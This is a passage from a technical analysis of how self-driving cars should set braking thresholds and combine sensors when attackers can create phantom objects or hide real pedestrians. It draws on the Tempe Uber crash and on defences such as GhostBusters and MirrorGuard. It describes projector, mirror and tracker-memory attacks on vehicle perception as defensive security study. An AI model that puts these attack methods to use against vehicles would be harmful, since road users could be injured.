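| 1.8 (minimax) | 116 | 115 | 116 |
| 2.3 (80% phantoms) | 78 | 235 | 110 |

Setting the threshold by a guess about the attacker's motives reduces the expected harm by about 5%, but doubles the harm if the attacker wants the worse outcome. There is very little evidence about motives, so this looks like a poor trade. At the minimax threshold, both attacks do about the same harm, so the engineer doesn't have to know which one the attacker prefers. The engineer still needs estimates of n and of how far each attack can shift the scores, which are also uncertain.

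### Rare attacks beside ordinary driving

The minimax rule also leaves out ordinary errors, which is a more serious weakness. *Detection and Mitigation of Attacks on Transportation Networks* (Laszka, Abbas and colleagues, 2018) raises this problem for traffic-light tampering, where attacks are so rare that investigating false alarms may cost more than early detection saves.

In the score example, even a large number of attacks barely changes the best threshold, because ordinary errors cause most of the total harm. The example has a million ordinary candidates, of which 1,000 are real. Adding ten hiding attempts lowers the threshold that minimizes total harm from 2.00 to 1.99. Adding 100, or one for every ten real objects, lowers it to 1.90. Adding ten thousand phantom attempts instead raises it to 2.02, or to 2.09 if each one does five times as much harm as ordinary false braking.

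The minimax threshold of 1.8 would increase the harm from ordinary errors by about 9% and reduce the worst-case harm per attack by 27%. It would reduce total harm only if attackers tried to hide more than about one real object in ten, which is far more than anyone has suggested.

Lisý and colleagues found something similar. They combined ordinary errors with strategic attacks and assumed that strategic attackers were as common as ordinary ones. Even so, in the two cases they plotted, the best fixed threshold chosen to account for strategic attackers did only slightly better than one chosen without considering them.

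A fleet-wide average can still hide a local problem. For example, a hacked billboard could be used to attack every car on one street while attacks remain very rare across the fleet. An operator can route cars away from that street or have the billboard switched off, which would help more than changing the threshold in every city. The minimax calculation is therefore more useful for checking how badly a threshold could fail under attack than for choosing one.

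### Deaths and delays on one scale

The harm ratio combines very different losses, from a pedestrian's death to a blocked road. An engineer can put them on one scale by assigning each a monetary value, but the threshold is sensitive to the values chosen. If the effective ratio is 10 to 1 instead of 5 to 1, the balanced threshold falls from 1.8 to 1.5, and the car brakes for 6.6% of harmless candidates instead of 3.6%. If the ratio is 2.5 to 1, the threshold rises to 2.1 and the car brakes for 1.8% of them. People who agree on all the facts could easily differ by a factor of two in how they compare a death with thousands of minor disruptions.

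The two harms also fall on different people. The car's passengers benefit from a smoother ride, but pedestrians don't. Drivers behind the car gain nothing from its caution and may be hurt by it. Adding the harms into a single total treats moving risk from passengers to pedestrians as neutral if the total stays the same. Some people would reject that trade, but the minimax formula doesn't account for who bears the risk.

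### Capping misses first

An engineer can avoid stating a harm ratio by limiting how often the car may miss a real object under a hiding attack, then minimising how often phantoms succeed within that limit. This is the Neyman–Pearson approach with the two errors swapped. Hu and colleagues note that the swap makes sense where a missed detection is worse than a false alarm, such as in the search for vulnerabilities in web services.

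For a detector with a single score, the engineer finds the highest threshold that still meets the limit, because any lower threshold would only make phantom attacks more likely to succeed. The table uses the original attack strengths, where phantom attacks raise scores by 2 and hiding attacks lower them by 1.

| Limit on hiding success | Highest threshold allowed | Phantoms succeed | Harmless candidates braked for | Implied harm ratio |
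| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | −0.1 | 98% | 54% | 980 to 1 |
| 1% | 0.7 | 91% | 25% | 91 to 1 |
| 5% | 1.4 | 74% | 9% | 15 to 1 |
| 10% | 1.7 | 61% | 4% | 6 to 1 |

The last column is the effective harm ratio at which the minimax rule would give the same threshold. A limit on misses therefore still implies a judgement about relative harm, though less visibly. But regulators and the public can understand and debate a limit of "no more than one hidden pedestrian in ten" more easily than a ratio of "six to one per unit of attacker effort".

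The limit also requires less information about the attacker. The threshold depends on how far a hiding attack can lower a real object's score, but not on the strength, number or timing of phantoms, so the engineer doesn't have to revise it when someone invents a better projector. Tondi and colleagues find a similar advantage in their Neyman–Pearson game. For long sequences, the defender has a rule that is best whatever the attacker does within the allowed distortion. In the version that adds the two errors together, the defender has to predict the attack to choose the best defence.

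Lowering the threshold to protect against hiding attacks makes phantom attacks easier, even if nobody tries to hide anything. If the 1% limit applied only to ordinary misses, the threshold could be 1.7 and phantoms would succeed 63% of the time. Applying the same limit to hiding attacks lowers the threshold to 0.7 and raises phantom success to 91%. This helps a phantom attacker exactly as much as keeping the threshold at 1.7 and letting the phantom add 3 to the score instead of 2. Tondi and colleagues prove the corresponding result for their game, that an attacker who can distort both sources is as effective as one who can distort only one of them by the combined amount.

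A strict limit can also be unusable, because few passengers would accept a car that brakes for a quarter of all harmless candidates. An engineer may therefore have to set a strict limit for ordinary misses and a looser one for misses under attack. If the limits are 0.5% and 10%, the ordinary limit allows a threshold of up to 1.4 and the attack limit allows up to 1.7. The car has to meet both, so it uses 1.4. Hiding then succeeds about 6% of the time and phantoms succeed 72% of the time. The looser limit is defensible because attacks are probably much rarer than ordinary encounters with pedestrians, but the engineer should revisit it if attacks become more common.

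A phantom success rate of 72% is still high, but raising the threshold to reduce it would break the limit on misses. Better evidence would allow a higher threshold. If real objects' scores centred on 6 instead of 4 and the attacks shifted scores by the same amounts, a threshold of 3.4 would meet the same two limits, and phantoms would succeed only 8% of the time.

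## Using short waits and partial braking instead of a single threshold

With a single threshold, the car must choose at once between braking fully and driving on. In the score example, a threshold of 1.4 limited hiding attacks to a 6% success rate, but the car braked for 72% of phantoms. Most objects come into view before the car has to brake hard, so it can often wait for a few more frames while braking gently, or approach more slowly in the first place.

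Suppose that in the running case the shape first appears 14 m ahead, as a pedestrian might when stepping out between parked cars. The table compares three responses. Its figures are illustrative and ignore brake lag. The last column assumes a following driver who is one second behind and reacts after 1.75 s.

| Response | Real pedestrian | Phantom that vanishes after 0.3 s | Phantom that stays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
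| Full braking at once | Stops in 12.1 m, no impact | Loses about 9 km/h if the car then releases the brakes | Rear impact at about 46 km/h |
| Wait 0.3 s, then brake fully | Impact at about 21 km/h | No effect | Rear impact at about 46 km/h |
| Brake at 3 m/s² for 0.3 s, then fully | Impact at about 11 km/h | Loses about 3 km/h | Rear impact at about 40 km/h |

Without braking, the car travels 4.2 m during the wait. Gentle braking shortens that distance by only 13 cm, but it also slows the car by 0.9 m/s, which shortens the full stop that follows by 1.5 m. On Monfort and Mueller's curve, the risk of serious or fatal injury is about 8% at 21 km/h and 3% at 11 km/h.

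Braking at about 4.1 m/s² during the wait would avoid hitting a real pedestrian. In this case, that is also just gentle enough to avoid a rear-end collision if the object is a phantom that soon vanishes, because a follower one second behind can cope with up to about 4.3 m/s².

### The latest useful moment to brake

How long the car can afford to check depends on when it must start braking fully. For a stationary object at distance d, a car travelling at speed v with maximum deceleration b has:

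time to spare = (d − v²/(2b)) / v

The car can wait only until the last moment at which full braking still avoids an impact. At 14 m, it has 0.14 s to spare, enough for one more frame at ten frames a second but not for three. Braking gently while it waits gives it more time.

| Distance at which the object appears | Time to spare at constant speed | Time to spare while braking at 3 m/s² |
| --- | --- | --- |
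| 12 m | None | None |
| 14 m | 0.14 s | 0.23 s |
| 16 m | 0.28 s | 0.48 s |
| 20 m | 0.57 s | 1.03 s |
| 25 m | 0.93 s | 1.87 s |
| 40 m | 2.0 s | No limit, because 3 m/s² stops the car in 32 m |

Brake lag shortens all these times. It adds 4 to 5 m to the stopping distance in the running case, so even if the car braked immediately, it would hit a pedestrian 14 m away at 20 to 25 km/h.

The car doesn't know its stopping distance exactly either. Taş, Brusius and Stiller (2023), in *Decision-theoretic MPC*, approximate the variance of the braking distance as:

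σ² ≈ (v/b)² × σ_v² + (v²/(2b²))² × σ_b²

Here σ_v and σ_b are the standard deviations of the speed and the deceleration. Suppose they are 0.2 m/s and 0.5 m/s². The standard deviation of the braking distance is then 0.83 m. To be 99% sure of stopping in time, the car needs a margin of 1.9 m, which is all it has at 14 m, so a car designed for that much certainty would have to brake immediately.

### Waiting for a few more frames

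A persistence rule reduces false braking because most accidental false detections don't last. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Ghost Images in Automotive Radar* (2020) shows an example in which the software mistook a ghost object for a real one in a single frame but recognised it as a ghost in the frames just before and after. A tracker could suppress such an error. Taş and Stiller write that a phantom's low existence probability typically falls to nothing in less than half a second.

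The rule makes late detections worse. A wait of 0.3 s does no harm when an object appears at 40 m, but at 14 m it causes an impact the car could have avoided. A fixed number of frames is therefore a poor choice. An engineer could instead tie the wait to the time left before the car must brake, which would allow five more frames for an object at 20 m, two at 16 m, one at 14 m and none at 12 m.

An adaptive attacker who wants the car to brake can make the phantom last longer. This takes no extra skill with a projector, and a mirror phantom persists as long as the geometry is right. *MirrorGuard* (2026) reports that Autoware's standard tracker identified a mirror phantom as a car on most simulated drives along a straight route. In 216 real lidar scans containing a phantom, one detector labelled it a car in only 13 and another in four. But a simpler method that groups nearby laser points still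 turned the phantom into an obstacle for the tracker to follow.

A persistence rule helps an attacker who wants to hide a real object, because interrupting the detections may be enough. Suppose that under attack the detector still finds a pedestrian in 70% of frames, independently in each frame. A rule that requires three detections in a row then takes 6.4 frames on average to confirm the pedestrian, and one that requires six in a row takes 25. At ten frames a second, 25 frames take 2.5 s, during which the car in the running case covers 35 m. A rule that accepts any three detections, consecutive or not, takes only 4.3 frames on average, but it admits more accidental false detections.

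Trackers also keep tracking objects for a while after the detector loses them. According to *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (2019), an attacker who targets only the detector therefore has to fool it for at least 60 consecutive frames to erase an object in a common setup. Even with a 98% success rate per frame, the chance of 60 successes in a row would be only about 30% if frames were independent.

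But the same work found that an attacker who exploits the tracker's memory needs to interfere with only two or three frames on average. This can make a real object disappear until the tracker confirms it again, or keep a false object in place for as long as the memory lasts. A persistence rule should therefore count fresh detections, not frames in which the tracker assumes the object is still there.

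A long memory also lets an attacker slow the tracker down. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) explains that false detections can pile up because unmatched tracks survive from frame to frame. With a limit of 500 detections per frame and a memory of 60 frames, the tracker could have to handle 30,000 tracks. Limiting the detections per frame is therefore not enough to keep the tracker fast, and any extra processing time delays braking.

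### The one-second wait in Tempe

The 2018 Uber crash shows the danger of a wait that comes too late. According to the NTSB, the car was travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h) when its radar first detected a woman pushing a bicycle across the road, 5.6 s before impact. Over the next four seconds, the software classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software ignored her earlier positions when predicting her path, so it failed to predict that she would cross in front of the car.

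At 1.2 s before impact, the software detected that she was in the car's path and that the car could no longer steer around her. Avoiding her required harder braking than Uber allowed, so the software began the one-second pause that Uber had added to guard against false alarms. The pause gave the software time to verify the hazard and look for another path, and the operator time to take over.

The NTSB found that the car alerted the operator only when the one-second pause ended, 0.2 s before impact, not during the pause as IEEE Spectrum reported. The software then planned only a gradual slowdown, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an unavoidable impact less severe. The operator took the wheel 0.02 s before the car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

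NTSB's figures allow a rough estimate of the pause's effect. The car was about 22 m from the point of impact when the pause began. Police estimated that the car could brake at 0.92 g (9 m/s²) on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 m, ignoring brake lag. The software therefore detected the emergency at about the last moment when braking could have stopped the car before impact, but the pause delayed braking.

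Removing the pause alone would not have reduced the impact speed much. Braking at Uber's limit of 7 m/s² would have reduced it to about 28 km/h if the car had reached that deceleration immediately. But Uber also limited how quickly the deceleration could build up, to 5 m/s³, so reaching 7 m/s² would have taken 1.4 s. With both limits in place and no pause, the car would still have hit her at about 56 km/h.

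The car had also been detecting something in or near its path for 4.4 s before the pause began. A persistence rule that counted detections of any class would have confirmed an object long before then. The software had enough frames but discarded much of the information in them, so it was still checking for a hazard in its last second.

Uber's worry about needless braking was understandable. Between September 2016 and March 2018, its test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB doesn't say how many of those followed a false alarm. But when a pause relies on a human to intervene, its safety depends on that person's attention. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road, because she was distracted by her phone, as the probable cause of the Tempe crash. It listed Uber's inadequate risk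 assessment and oversight among the contributing factors.

Volvo simulated how its AEB, which Uber had switched off, would have responded. Assuming ideal sensors, it would have started braking 1.4 s before impact. It avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. In many of these cases, slowing the car gave her time to walk clear, an effect the stopping-distance formula leaves out.

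After the crash, Uber removed the pause, allowed deceleration to build up four times as fast, and let the car brake hard even when it could not avoid an impact. Uber reported no increase in hard braking for false alarms. This is encouraging, but Uber had also reduced its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 mph and was testing on a one-mile loop.

### Braking gently while the evidence builds

Gentle braking lets the car respond before it has decided whether an object is real. The planner that Taş and Stiller proposed works out two manoeuvres together, one that ignores the object and one that brakes for it. In its simplest form, it minimises:

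(1 − p) × cost of the manoeuvre that ignores the object + p × cost of the manoeuvre that brakes

Here p is the probability that the object exists. Both manoeuvres must start with the same short stretch of motion, and the car carries out only that stretch before planning again. The car slows slightly if p is low, and the next plan slows it more if p rises.

Whatever the value of p, the car must still be able to stop in front of the object by braking fully. Even an improbable object can therefore cause full braking once the car reaches the last moment when it could still stop in time. This is more cautious than the expected-cost rule, which lets the car ignore an object that is sufficiently unlikely to be real.

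Taş and colleagues later simulated a possible vehicle 15 m ahead, moving at 2 m/s, with an even chance of being real. In one version the uncertainty cleared up after 0.3 s, and in the other it remained. A conventional planner treated the vehicle as real in both. The new planner reacted more gently while keeping full braking available. The simulation shows that the method can handle an accidental phantom, but it did not include an attacker choosing the phantom's position or duration to defeat the method.

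In the score example, suppose the car brakes gently at scores above 1.4 but fully only above 2.8. A phantom attack then causes immediate full braking 21% of the time instead of 72%, and the car still ignores 6% of hidden pedestrians. But it now brakes only gently at first for about 36% of hidden pedestrians, and it still slows for about 8% of harmless candidates. Gentle braking makes these false responses less harmful but doesn't make them rarer, and they will become more common if an engineer lowers the first threshold because they do less harm.

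When a pedestrian appears 20 m ahead and a hiding attack keeps the score between the two thresholds, a car that never brakes harder than 3 m/s² hits the pedestrian at about 31 km/h. That is much better than 50 km/h, but full braking would have avoided the impact. Requiring full braking at the latest useful moment solves this problem, but it also lets a phantom cause a full stop if the evidence is still unclear by then.

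A phantom attacker can therefore keep the image visible until the car has to brake fully, or show it repeatedly. Each 0.3 s appearance slows the car by about 3 km/h, so several in succession could slow it considerably or make it brake and release over and over.

### Driving slower where the view is short

Lower speed gives the car more time to check. At 40 km/h, the car in the 14 m example has 0.57 s to spare, four times as much as at 50 km/h. If the car can see only a distance S ahead and needs time t to check an object, its speed has to satisfy:

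v²/(2b) + v × t ≤ S

A vehicle that can see 14 m ahead and brakes fully at 8 m/s² can stop within that distance from 46 km/h if it spends 0.3 s checking before it brakes. The maximum speed falls to 41 km/h with a check of 0.5 s and to 32 km/h with a check of one second.

*Limited Visibility and Uncertainty Aware Motion Planning for Automated Driving* (2018) presents a method for avoiding collisions when perception is uncertain, the view is limited and other road users break the rules. Taş and Stiller build on it by assuming that a vehicle could be just beyond the visible area and leaving enough room to stop before reaching it.

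The car has to slow down early for this to help. When Taş and colleagues simulated a junction with buildings blocking the view, a car with a short sensor range recognised the junction late and had to brake more harshly. Their results suggest that a sensor range above 50 m may not always help further in towns, because buildings and bends limit the view anyway.

Slowing down reduces the harm from missed detections, including cases where the car never detects the pedestrian. The risk of death is about 3% at 40 km/h, compared with 10% at 50 km/h. Slowing down also reduces the harm from a false full stop, because the car behind is travelling more slowly. But it creates more needless caution, because the car slows wherever someone might be hidden, and usually nobody is. Driving 100 m takes 1.8 s longer at 40 km/h than at 50 km/h.

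An attacker who wants to delay the car could block its view, for example with a parked van, or interfere with its sensors so that it registers poor visibility. An attacker hiding an object would want the car to register good visibility. In Yahia and colleagues' mirror tests, the lidar data looked like ordinary open ground where the cone stood, so a car that slows only when its data look poor would not have slowed down there.

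### A simulation of the safeguards

In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl tested safeguards similar to these three changes. They simulated a car with a lidar detector, a simple tracker, adaptive cruise control and AEB that braked when the estimated time to collision fell below 1.2 s. They ran 720 baseline simulations, 120 in each of six scenarios, including highway driving, stop-and-go traffic and vehicles cutting in. Emergency braking occurred in 6.1% of these runs, always for a real hazard.

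The team then repeated the scenarios with errors in the list of objects that the controllers received.

| Injected error | Result | Baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lead vehicle disappears for more than 0.4 s on a highway | Collisions in 27.3% of runs | No collisions |
| Real obstacles disappear in stop-and-go traffic | Gap below 1 m in 34.6% of runs | 2.3% of runs |
| Phantom on a highway | Emergency braking in 41.8% of runs | Emergency braking only for real hazards |
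| Distance overestimated by 20% on a highway | Braking 0.5 s later on average | Normal braking time |
| Detections that come and go between frames | Repeated switching between braking and accelerating in 52.4% of runs | None |

No car collided with a phantom, but in 38.7% of the affected highway runs, the headway fell below 1.2 s right after the false braking.

The first safeguard, a persistence rule, allowed emergency braking only after an obstacle had appeared in three consecutive frames. It reduced false emergency braking by 63.7%. The second limited how quickly the braking command could change, and eliminated the repeated switching in 78.5% of affected runs. The third was a cautious fallback that reduced speed when perception became unstable. It cut highway collisions after a disappearance from 27.3% to 9.4% but increased average travel time by 6.8%.

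With all safeguards on, collisions across all scenarios fell by 68.9% and false emergency braking by 54.1%. The persistence rule alone had reduced false emergency braking by more. The other safeguards may have caused or prolonged some braking, but Ganiuly and colleagues don't separate their effects. They also don't report whether the persistence rule alone caused more collisions, which an engineer would need to know to judge the rule's drawbacks.

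The persistence result depends heavily on how long the phantoms lasted. In 72.6% of the false braking cases, the phantom was present for less than 0.3 s, or about three frames at ten frames a second. If an attacker had kept every phantom visible for a second, the same rule would have delayed the braking slightly but not prevented it. Ganiuly and colleagues injected the errors directly instead of reproducing real attacks, and they did not test an attacker who adapts to the safeguards. Such an attacker could hide an object without making perception look unstable, or deliberately make perception look unstable to slow the car.

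Some of the baseline figures also conflict. The shortest time to collision was 1.6 s, which should not have triggered a brake set to activate at 1.2 s. Ganiuly and colleagues also give 6.0 m/s² as the highest deceleration during baseline emergency braking, but say that 4.8% of baseline events exceeded 6.5 m/s². Differences in measurement could explain the conflicts. The direction of the results is plausible, but the exact percentages are a weak basis for setting tolerances.

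### Phantoms that appear too late to check

An adaptive attacker can make a phantom appear when the car has no time to wait. The road drawing that Shuvo and Hossain simulated does this through its geometry. For a car travelling at 30 to 40 mph, the illusion typically begins only about 8 m ahead, at what they call the "point of no return".

In the running case, the car can't stop within 8 m. If the object is a real pedestrian, braking at once reduces the impact speed to 29 km/h, with about a 15% risk of serious or fatal injury. Waiting 0.3 s leaves the impact speed at 41 km/h, with a risk of about 35%. The car therefore has to decide whether to brake on the first frame or two, and neither a persistence rule nor gentle braking avoids that decision. The braking threshold again determines which error the car makes, and the minimax rule applies as before.

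The car can still limit the harm by releasing the brakes quickly. If it brakes fully for 8 m and passes over the drawing without an impact, it can then hold its speed at 29 km/h. A follower one second behind loses about 10 m of the 13.9 m gap and avoids the crash that a full stop would cause. Driving through the object's apparent position is good evidence that nothing was there, so releasing the brakes at that point is much safer than releasing them whenever a detection disappears. An attacker who wants to cause a full stop then has to keep a phantom in front of the car for longer, which gives the car's other sensors more time to check it.

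## Combining sensors and phantom checks without making hiding easier

How much a car's other sensors help against a lasting phantom depends on how the car combines their reports. A rule that lets one sensor overrule the rest protects against phantoms, but an attacker who wants to hide a pedestrian then has to defeat only that sensor.

### Voting among sensors

Suppose a car has n sensors and brakes when at least k of them report an object. An attacker then has to fool k sensors to create a phantom. The attacker has to blind n − k + 1 sensors to hide a real object, so that fewer than k still report it. The two numbers always add up to n + 1.

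The table shows this for three sensors, with one, four and five for comparison. The error rates are illustrative, with each sensor independently missing 1% of real objects and reporting 1% of harmless candidates.

| Reports needed to brake | Sensors a phantom must fool | Sensors hiding must blind | Harmless candidates braked for | Real objects missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 1 | 1% | 1% |
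| 1 of 3 | 1 | 3 | 3% | 0.0001% |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.0001% | 3% |
| 2 of 4 | 2 | 3 | 0.06% | 0.0004% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.001% | 0.001% |

With three sensors, changing k makes one attack harder and the other easier. Adding an independent sensor to go from 2 of 3 to 2 of 4 makes hiding an object harder without making phantoms easier to create, but it doubles ordinary false detections because one more sensor can make a mistake. With 3 of 5, both attacks are harder than with 2 of 3, and both ordinary error rates fall to about a thirtieth.

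If Nassi and colleagues are right that their Tesla followed a "better safe than sorry" policy, it was using a 1-of-n rule, so the projector had to fool only the camera. The same rule would have made it very hard to hide a real pedestrian from that car.

A designer can choose k using the expected-cost rule for ordinary errors. With the error rates above, each sensor multiplies the odds that an object is real by 99 if it reports the object and divides them by 99 if it doesn't. Two reports out of three therefore give a likelihood ratio of 99, and one report gives 1/99. In the earlier example, where one candidate in 1,000 was real, the required ratio was about 1, so the car should wait for two reports. If one candidate in ten is real, the required ratio drops to 0.009, which is just below 1/99, so one report is enough.

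Only sensors that could detect the object should count towards n. Radar can't recognise a stop sign, so a car with one camera and two radars has only one vote on a sign. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a detailed road map as a second source of information about the fixed parts of a scene. Such a map could help expose a stop sign on a billboard, but it would not help with temporary signs, which they treat as part of the changing scene.

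### Testing three subsystems separately

A vote can also make a system much easier to test. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set a target of one safety-critical sensing error in a billion hours. Confirming that directly would take more than a billion hours of driving, or roughly 30 billion miles. They instead propose building three subsystems that use different technology and taking a majority vote on whether a situation is dangerous.

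Let p be the highest probability, per hour, that any one subsystem makes a safety-critical miss, and assume the same limit for ghosts. The majority is wrong only if at least two subsystems make the same kind of error together. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume that the probability of this for any given pair is at most c × p², where c allows for some dependence between the two. With three pairs and two kinds of error:

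probability of a fused error ≤ 6 × c × p²

If c = 1, a fused error rate of one per billion hours requires p to be about 0.000013, or one error in 77,000 hours. This is why they say a dataset of around 100,000 hours is enough if each subsystem is tested separately.

That figure is an order-of-magnitude estimate. A subsystem that fails once in 77,000 hours on average still has a 37% chance of running for 77,000 hours without an error. To be 95% confident that p is low enough, an engineer would need about 230,000 error-free hours, which is still several thousand times less than a billion.

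The saving depends on c, which is very hard to measure. If p is one in 77,000 hours and the errors are independent, a given pair of subsystems will fail together about once in six billion hours. A dataset of 100,000 hours would probably contain no joint failure, and finding none would reveal little about how often they occur. The engineer needs another reason to believe the errors are nearly independent.

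Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues base their case on how the sensors work. Radar works well in bad weather, but irrelevant metal objects can cause errors in it that they rarely cause in a camera. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but in different ways. The camera is more likely to miss an object, while the lidar may report a ghost because its pulses reflect off particles in the air. They also expect any subsystem that works poorly in fog to make the car drive slowly, so a needless emergency stop would do less harm. These are good reasons to expect a small c in ordinary driving, but none of them concerns an attacker.

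### One attack on several sensors

An attacker can deliberately make two sensors fail at once. Suppose that in one hour out of a million, an attack fools two of the three subsystems. The fused error rate is then at least one error per million hours, or 1,000 times the target, however rarely each subsystem fails by accident.

Researchers have studied attacks on several sensors at once. *MirrorGuard* cites a 2021 paper by Cao and colleagues, *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, on the security of cars that combine the two sensors. If an attacker can make one physical object undetectable to both, a 2-of-3 vote will miss it even when the third sensor works perfectly.

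An attacker could also combine two simpler methods, such as a projected figure for the camera and a mirror for the lidar. Both phantoms would have to appear in the same place at the same time, which is much harder than producing either one alone. A solid dummy in the road would be simpler, and because every sensor would correctly detect it, no vote among them could prevent the car from stopping.

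Several software modules can also depend on one sensor. A mirror changes the lidar's raw measurements, so the phantom reaches every module that uses them. In Autoware, these modules include the detector, the tracker and the occupancy grid, a map of occupied space. If an engineer counted their outputs as three votes that an object is real, one mirror could produce all three. An independent vote has to come from a sensor that measures something else, such as a thermal camera, which could reveal that a phantom gives off no heat. *MirrorGuard* notes that hot surroundings, rain, dirt on the lens and distant mirrors all make this check less reliable.

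### Phantom checks as vetoes

Instead of adding a sensor, an engineer can add software that checks detected objects for signs that they are phantoms. If this check can veto a detection, it and the detector behave like a 2-of-2 vote. An attacker must fool both to create a phantom but only one to hide a real object.

GhostBusters, which Nassi and colleagues proposed along with their attacks, is a check of this kind that uses only the camera. *Methods for Detecting Phantom Projection Attacks Against Computer Vision Algorithms* describes how it works, in a patent application published in 2023. Four small neural networks each judge one aspect of the object:

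- The context network examines the surroundings, with the object itself blanked out, to judge whether such an object belongs there. A sign without a post is suspicious, as is a pedestrian floating above the ground.
- The surface network looks for patterns that don't belong on the object, such as bricks or leaves showing through a projected sign.
- The light network examines brightness, because a projected sign gives off light differently from painted metal.
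- The depth network uses the movement of pixels between successive frames to judge whether the object has a plausible shape.

A fifth network combines what the other four extract and classifies the object as real or phantom. Nassi and colleagues report a true-positive rate of 0.994 with a false-positive rate of zero.

The safety implications of these rates depend on whether "positive" means a phantom or a real object. GhostBusters detects phantoms, so a positive is most naturally a phantom, which would mean the check caught 99.4% of phantoms and rejected no real objects in the test. If "positive" meant a real object, the check would have caught every phantom but rejected 0.6% of real objects, which would be far worse for a pedestrian. The first reading is very probably correct, because the team wants a very low false-positive rate on the grounds that a car detects millions of objects and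 nearly all of them are real.

Even on the better reading, the zero does not apply to pedestrians. The team trained and tested the check on road signs, using real signs filmed at night and phantom signs projected onto nine surfaces. The patent application also covers pedestrians, but that is a legal claim, not a test result. A real person can also look unusual in ways a real sign seldom does. Someone lying in the road is out of context, and a reflective jacket in the headlights is unusually bright.

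The zero error rate is also uncertain for signs. The test set had 5,108 images. If half of them showed real signs, no errors would still be consistent with a true error rate of up to about 0.12%. The actual rate could be higher because the team chose the threshold to produce no false positives.

### When a good check does more harm than good

Small error rates on real objects matter because most of the objects a car brakes for are real. Let r be the share of real objects that a veto wrongly cancels, and s the share of phantoms that it correctly cancels. The veto reduces expected harm only if:

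number of phantoms / number of real objects > (r × C_miss) / (s × C_false)

Both s and r are measured only on detections that would otherwise make the car brake. Suppose s is 99.4%, r is 0.1% and a miss is 1,000 times as bad as false braking. The veto is then worthwhile only if phantoms outnumber real objects. If r is 0.001%, it is worthwhile with about one phantom for every 100 real objects. An engineer can gain much more by reducing r than by raising s from 99.4% towards 100%.

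An attacker can also raise r. Shining a projector at a real pedestrian could make them look too bright and cover their clothes with a strange pattern, two of the signs GhostBusters checks for. The team tested the check against adaptive attackers, but only ones trying to get a phantom accepted. An engineer who wants to use it as a veto also needs to test it against attackers trying to get a real pedestrian rejected.

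### Removing mirror phantoms from lidar data

*MirrorGuard* describes a defence against mirror phantoms and measures its effect on real objects in much more detail. It uses three physical cues:

- Every laser pulse that produces the phantom must hit the mirror, so the phantom can appear only in directions that pass through the mirror's outline.
- The mirror is opaque. If the lidar reports a point directly behind it, the pulse can't have travelled there in a straight line.
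- The mirror weakens the pulse twice, once on the way out and once on the way back. If it reflects a share ρ of the light, the returning signal is ρ² times as strong as it would otherwise be. In real recordings, phantoms were only 14% to 17% as bright as the background at the same distance.

The software looks for large, flat, upright surfaces that could be mirrors and for groups of points that appear to lie behind them. If a group persists over several scans and passes the tests, the software deletes its points before any other module receives them. It has to delete the points themselves because Autoware also stops for unidentified obstacles, as the original attack showed.

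On nine recordings from the real mirror attack by Yahia and colleagues, MirrorGuard removed 96.31% of the points that formed the phantom. Of all the points it removed, 98.30% came from reflections.

A further test ran the full Autoware software in a simulator, with the mirror at two angles. At each angle, the car stopped in all ten attacked drives without MirrorGuard and never stopped with it. When a second car followed, with the same 1.75 s reaction time as in the running case, it hit the first car in all five attacked drives without MirrorGuard and in none of the five with it. The car didn't stop when the board was present but its reflection was switched off, so the reflection caused the stops.

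These results are clear, but they cover few conditions. The ten drives at each angle differed only in when the software started, so they were repeats of one attack. The car was also making a slow turn, in which its speed fell to about 2 m/s even without an attack. In separate simulations on a straight road, MirrorGuard worked at up to 30 km/h. At 35 km/h it missed the phantom in one of five drives at two of the mirror angles, because the phantom appeared in only three scans and the software needs four. The running case, at 50 km/h, is outside the tested range.

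Using physical cues seems to help with unfamiliar attacks. *MirrorGuard* compares the software with five detectors that learned from labelled examples. The one that found the most phantom points, LMNet, found 98% of them when its training data included the mirror's angle, but only 50% when the angle was outside the training range. A learned check such as GhostBusters could have a similar problem with a new kind of projector or surface.

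Checks based on physical cues can also miss phantoms. Two older defences against lasers fired at a lidar look for other inconsistencies, and neither flagged any of the 191 mirror phantoms in the comparison. A car may therefore need several checks. If any one check can cancel an object, and each wrongly cancels a different 0.1% of real objects, five checks will cancel 0.5% of them.

### What MirrorGuard does to real objects

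The 98.30% precision is the share of removed points that belonged to the phantom, so it doesn't give the chance of losing a pedestrian. The counts of wrongly removed points are more useful for judging that risk. MirrorGuard removed 483 of the 22.9 million points unrelated to the phantom. Behind the suspected mirrors, where mistakes are most likely, it removed 48 of 33,906, or 0.14%.

Results for whole objects matter more for planning. One of Autoware's detectors found 3,296 real objects in the original data and 3,275 of them after filtering, a loss of 0.6%. Losing an object for one scan is usually harmless, but losing it for several could delay braking.

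The researchers also ran the software on two recordings of ordinary city driving. It removed none of the 64,006 points from objects in the car's path. It removed points outside the path on three occasions, each time from a dark but real object. The two recordings contain 459 scans, or about 46 seconds of driving at ten scans a second, which is far too little to estimate how often the software would remove part of a pedestrian.

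To test an adaptive attacker, the researchers placed a real object next to the phantom and checked whether the software deleted the real object too. The software removed at most 7.2% of a pedestrian's points and 1.2% of a car's. A pedestrian who keeps about 93% of their points should usually remain detectable, although someone far away has few points to begin with.

This test is useful, but it probably doesn't cover the most dangerous case. The study's threat model leaves out attacks that aim to hide objects, and the attacker in this test could only put a phantom beside a real person. An attacker might instead try to make a real person appear to be behind a mirror. A flat sheet that reflects some laser pulses and lets others through could do this, because the software would treat the sheet as opaque. A person in dark clothing behind it might then match all three cues. Glass could cause the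 same error by accident, for example when someone steps out from behind a bus shelter. *MirrorGuard* says that distinguishing everyday reflections from attacks is an open problem and calls for a dedicated test of glass façades and wet roads.

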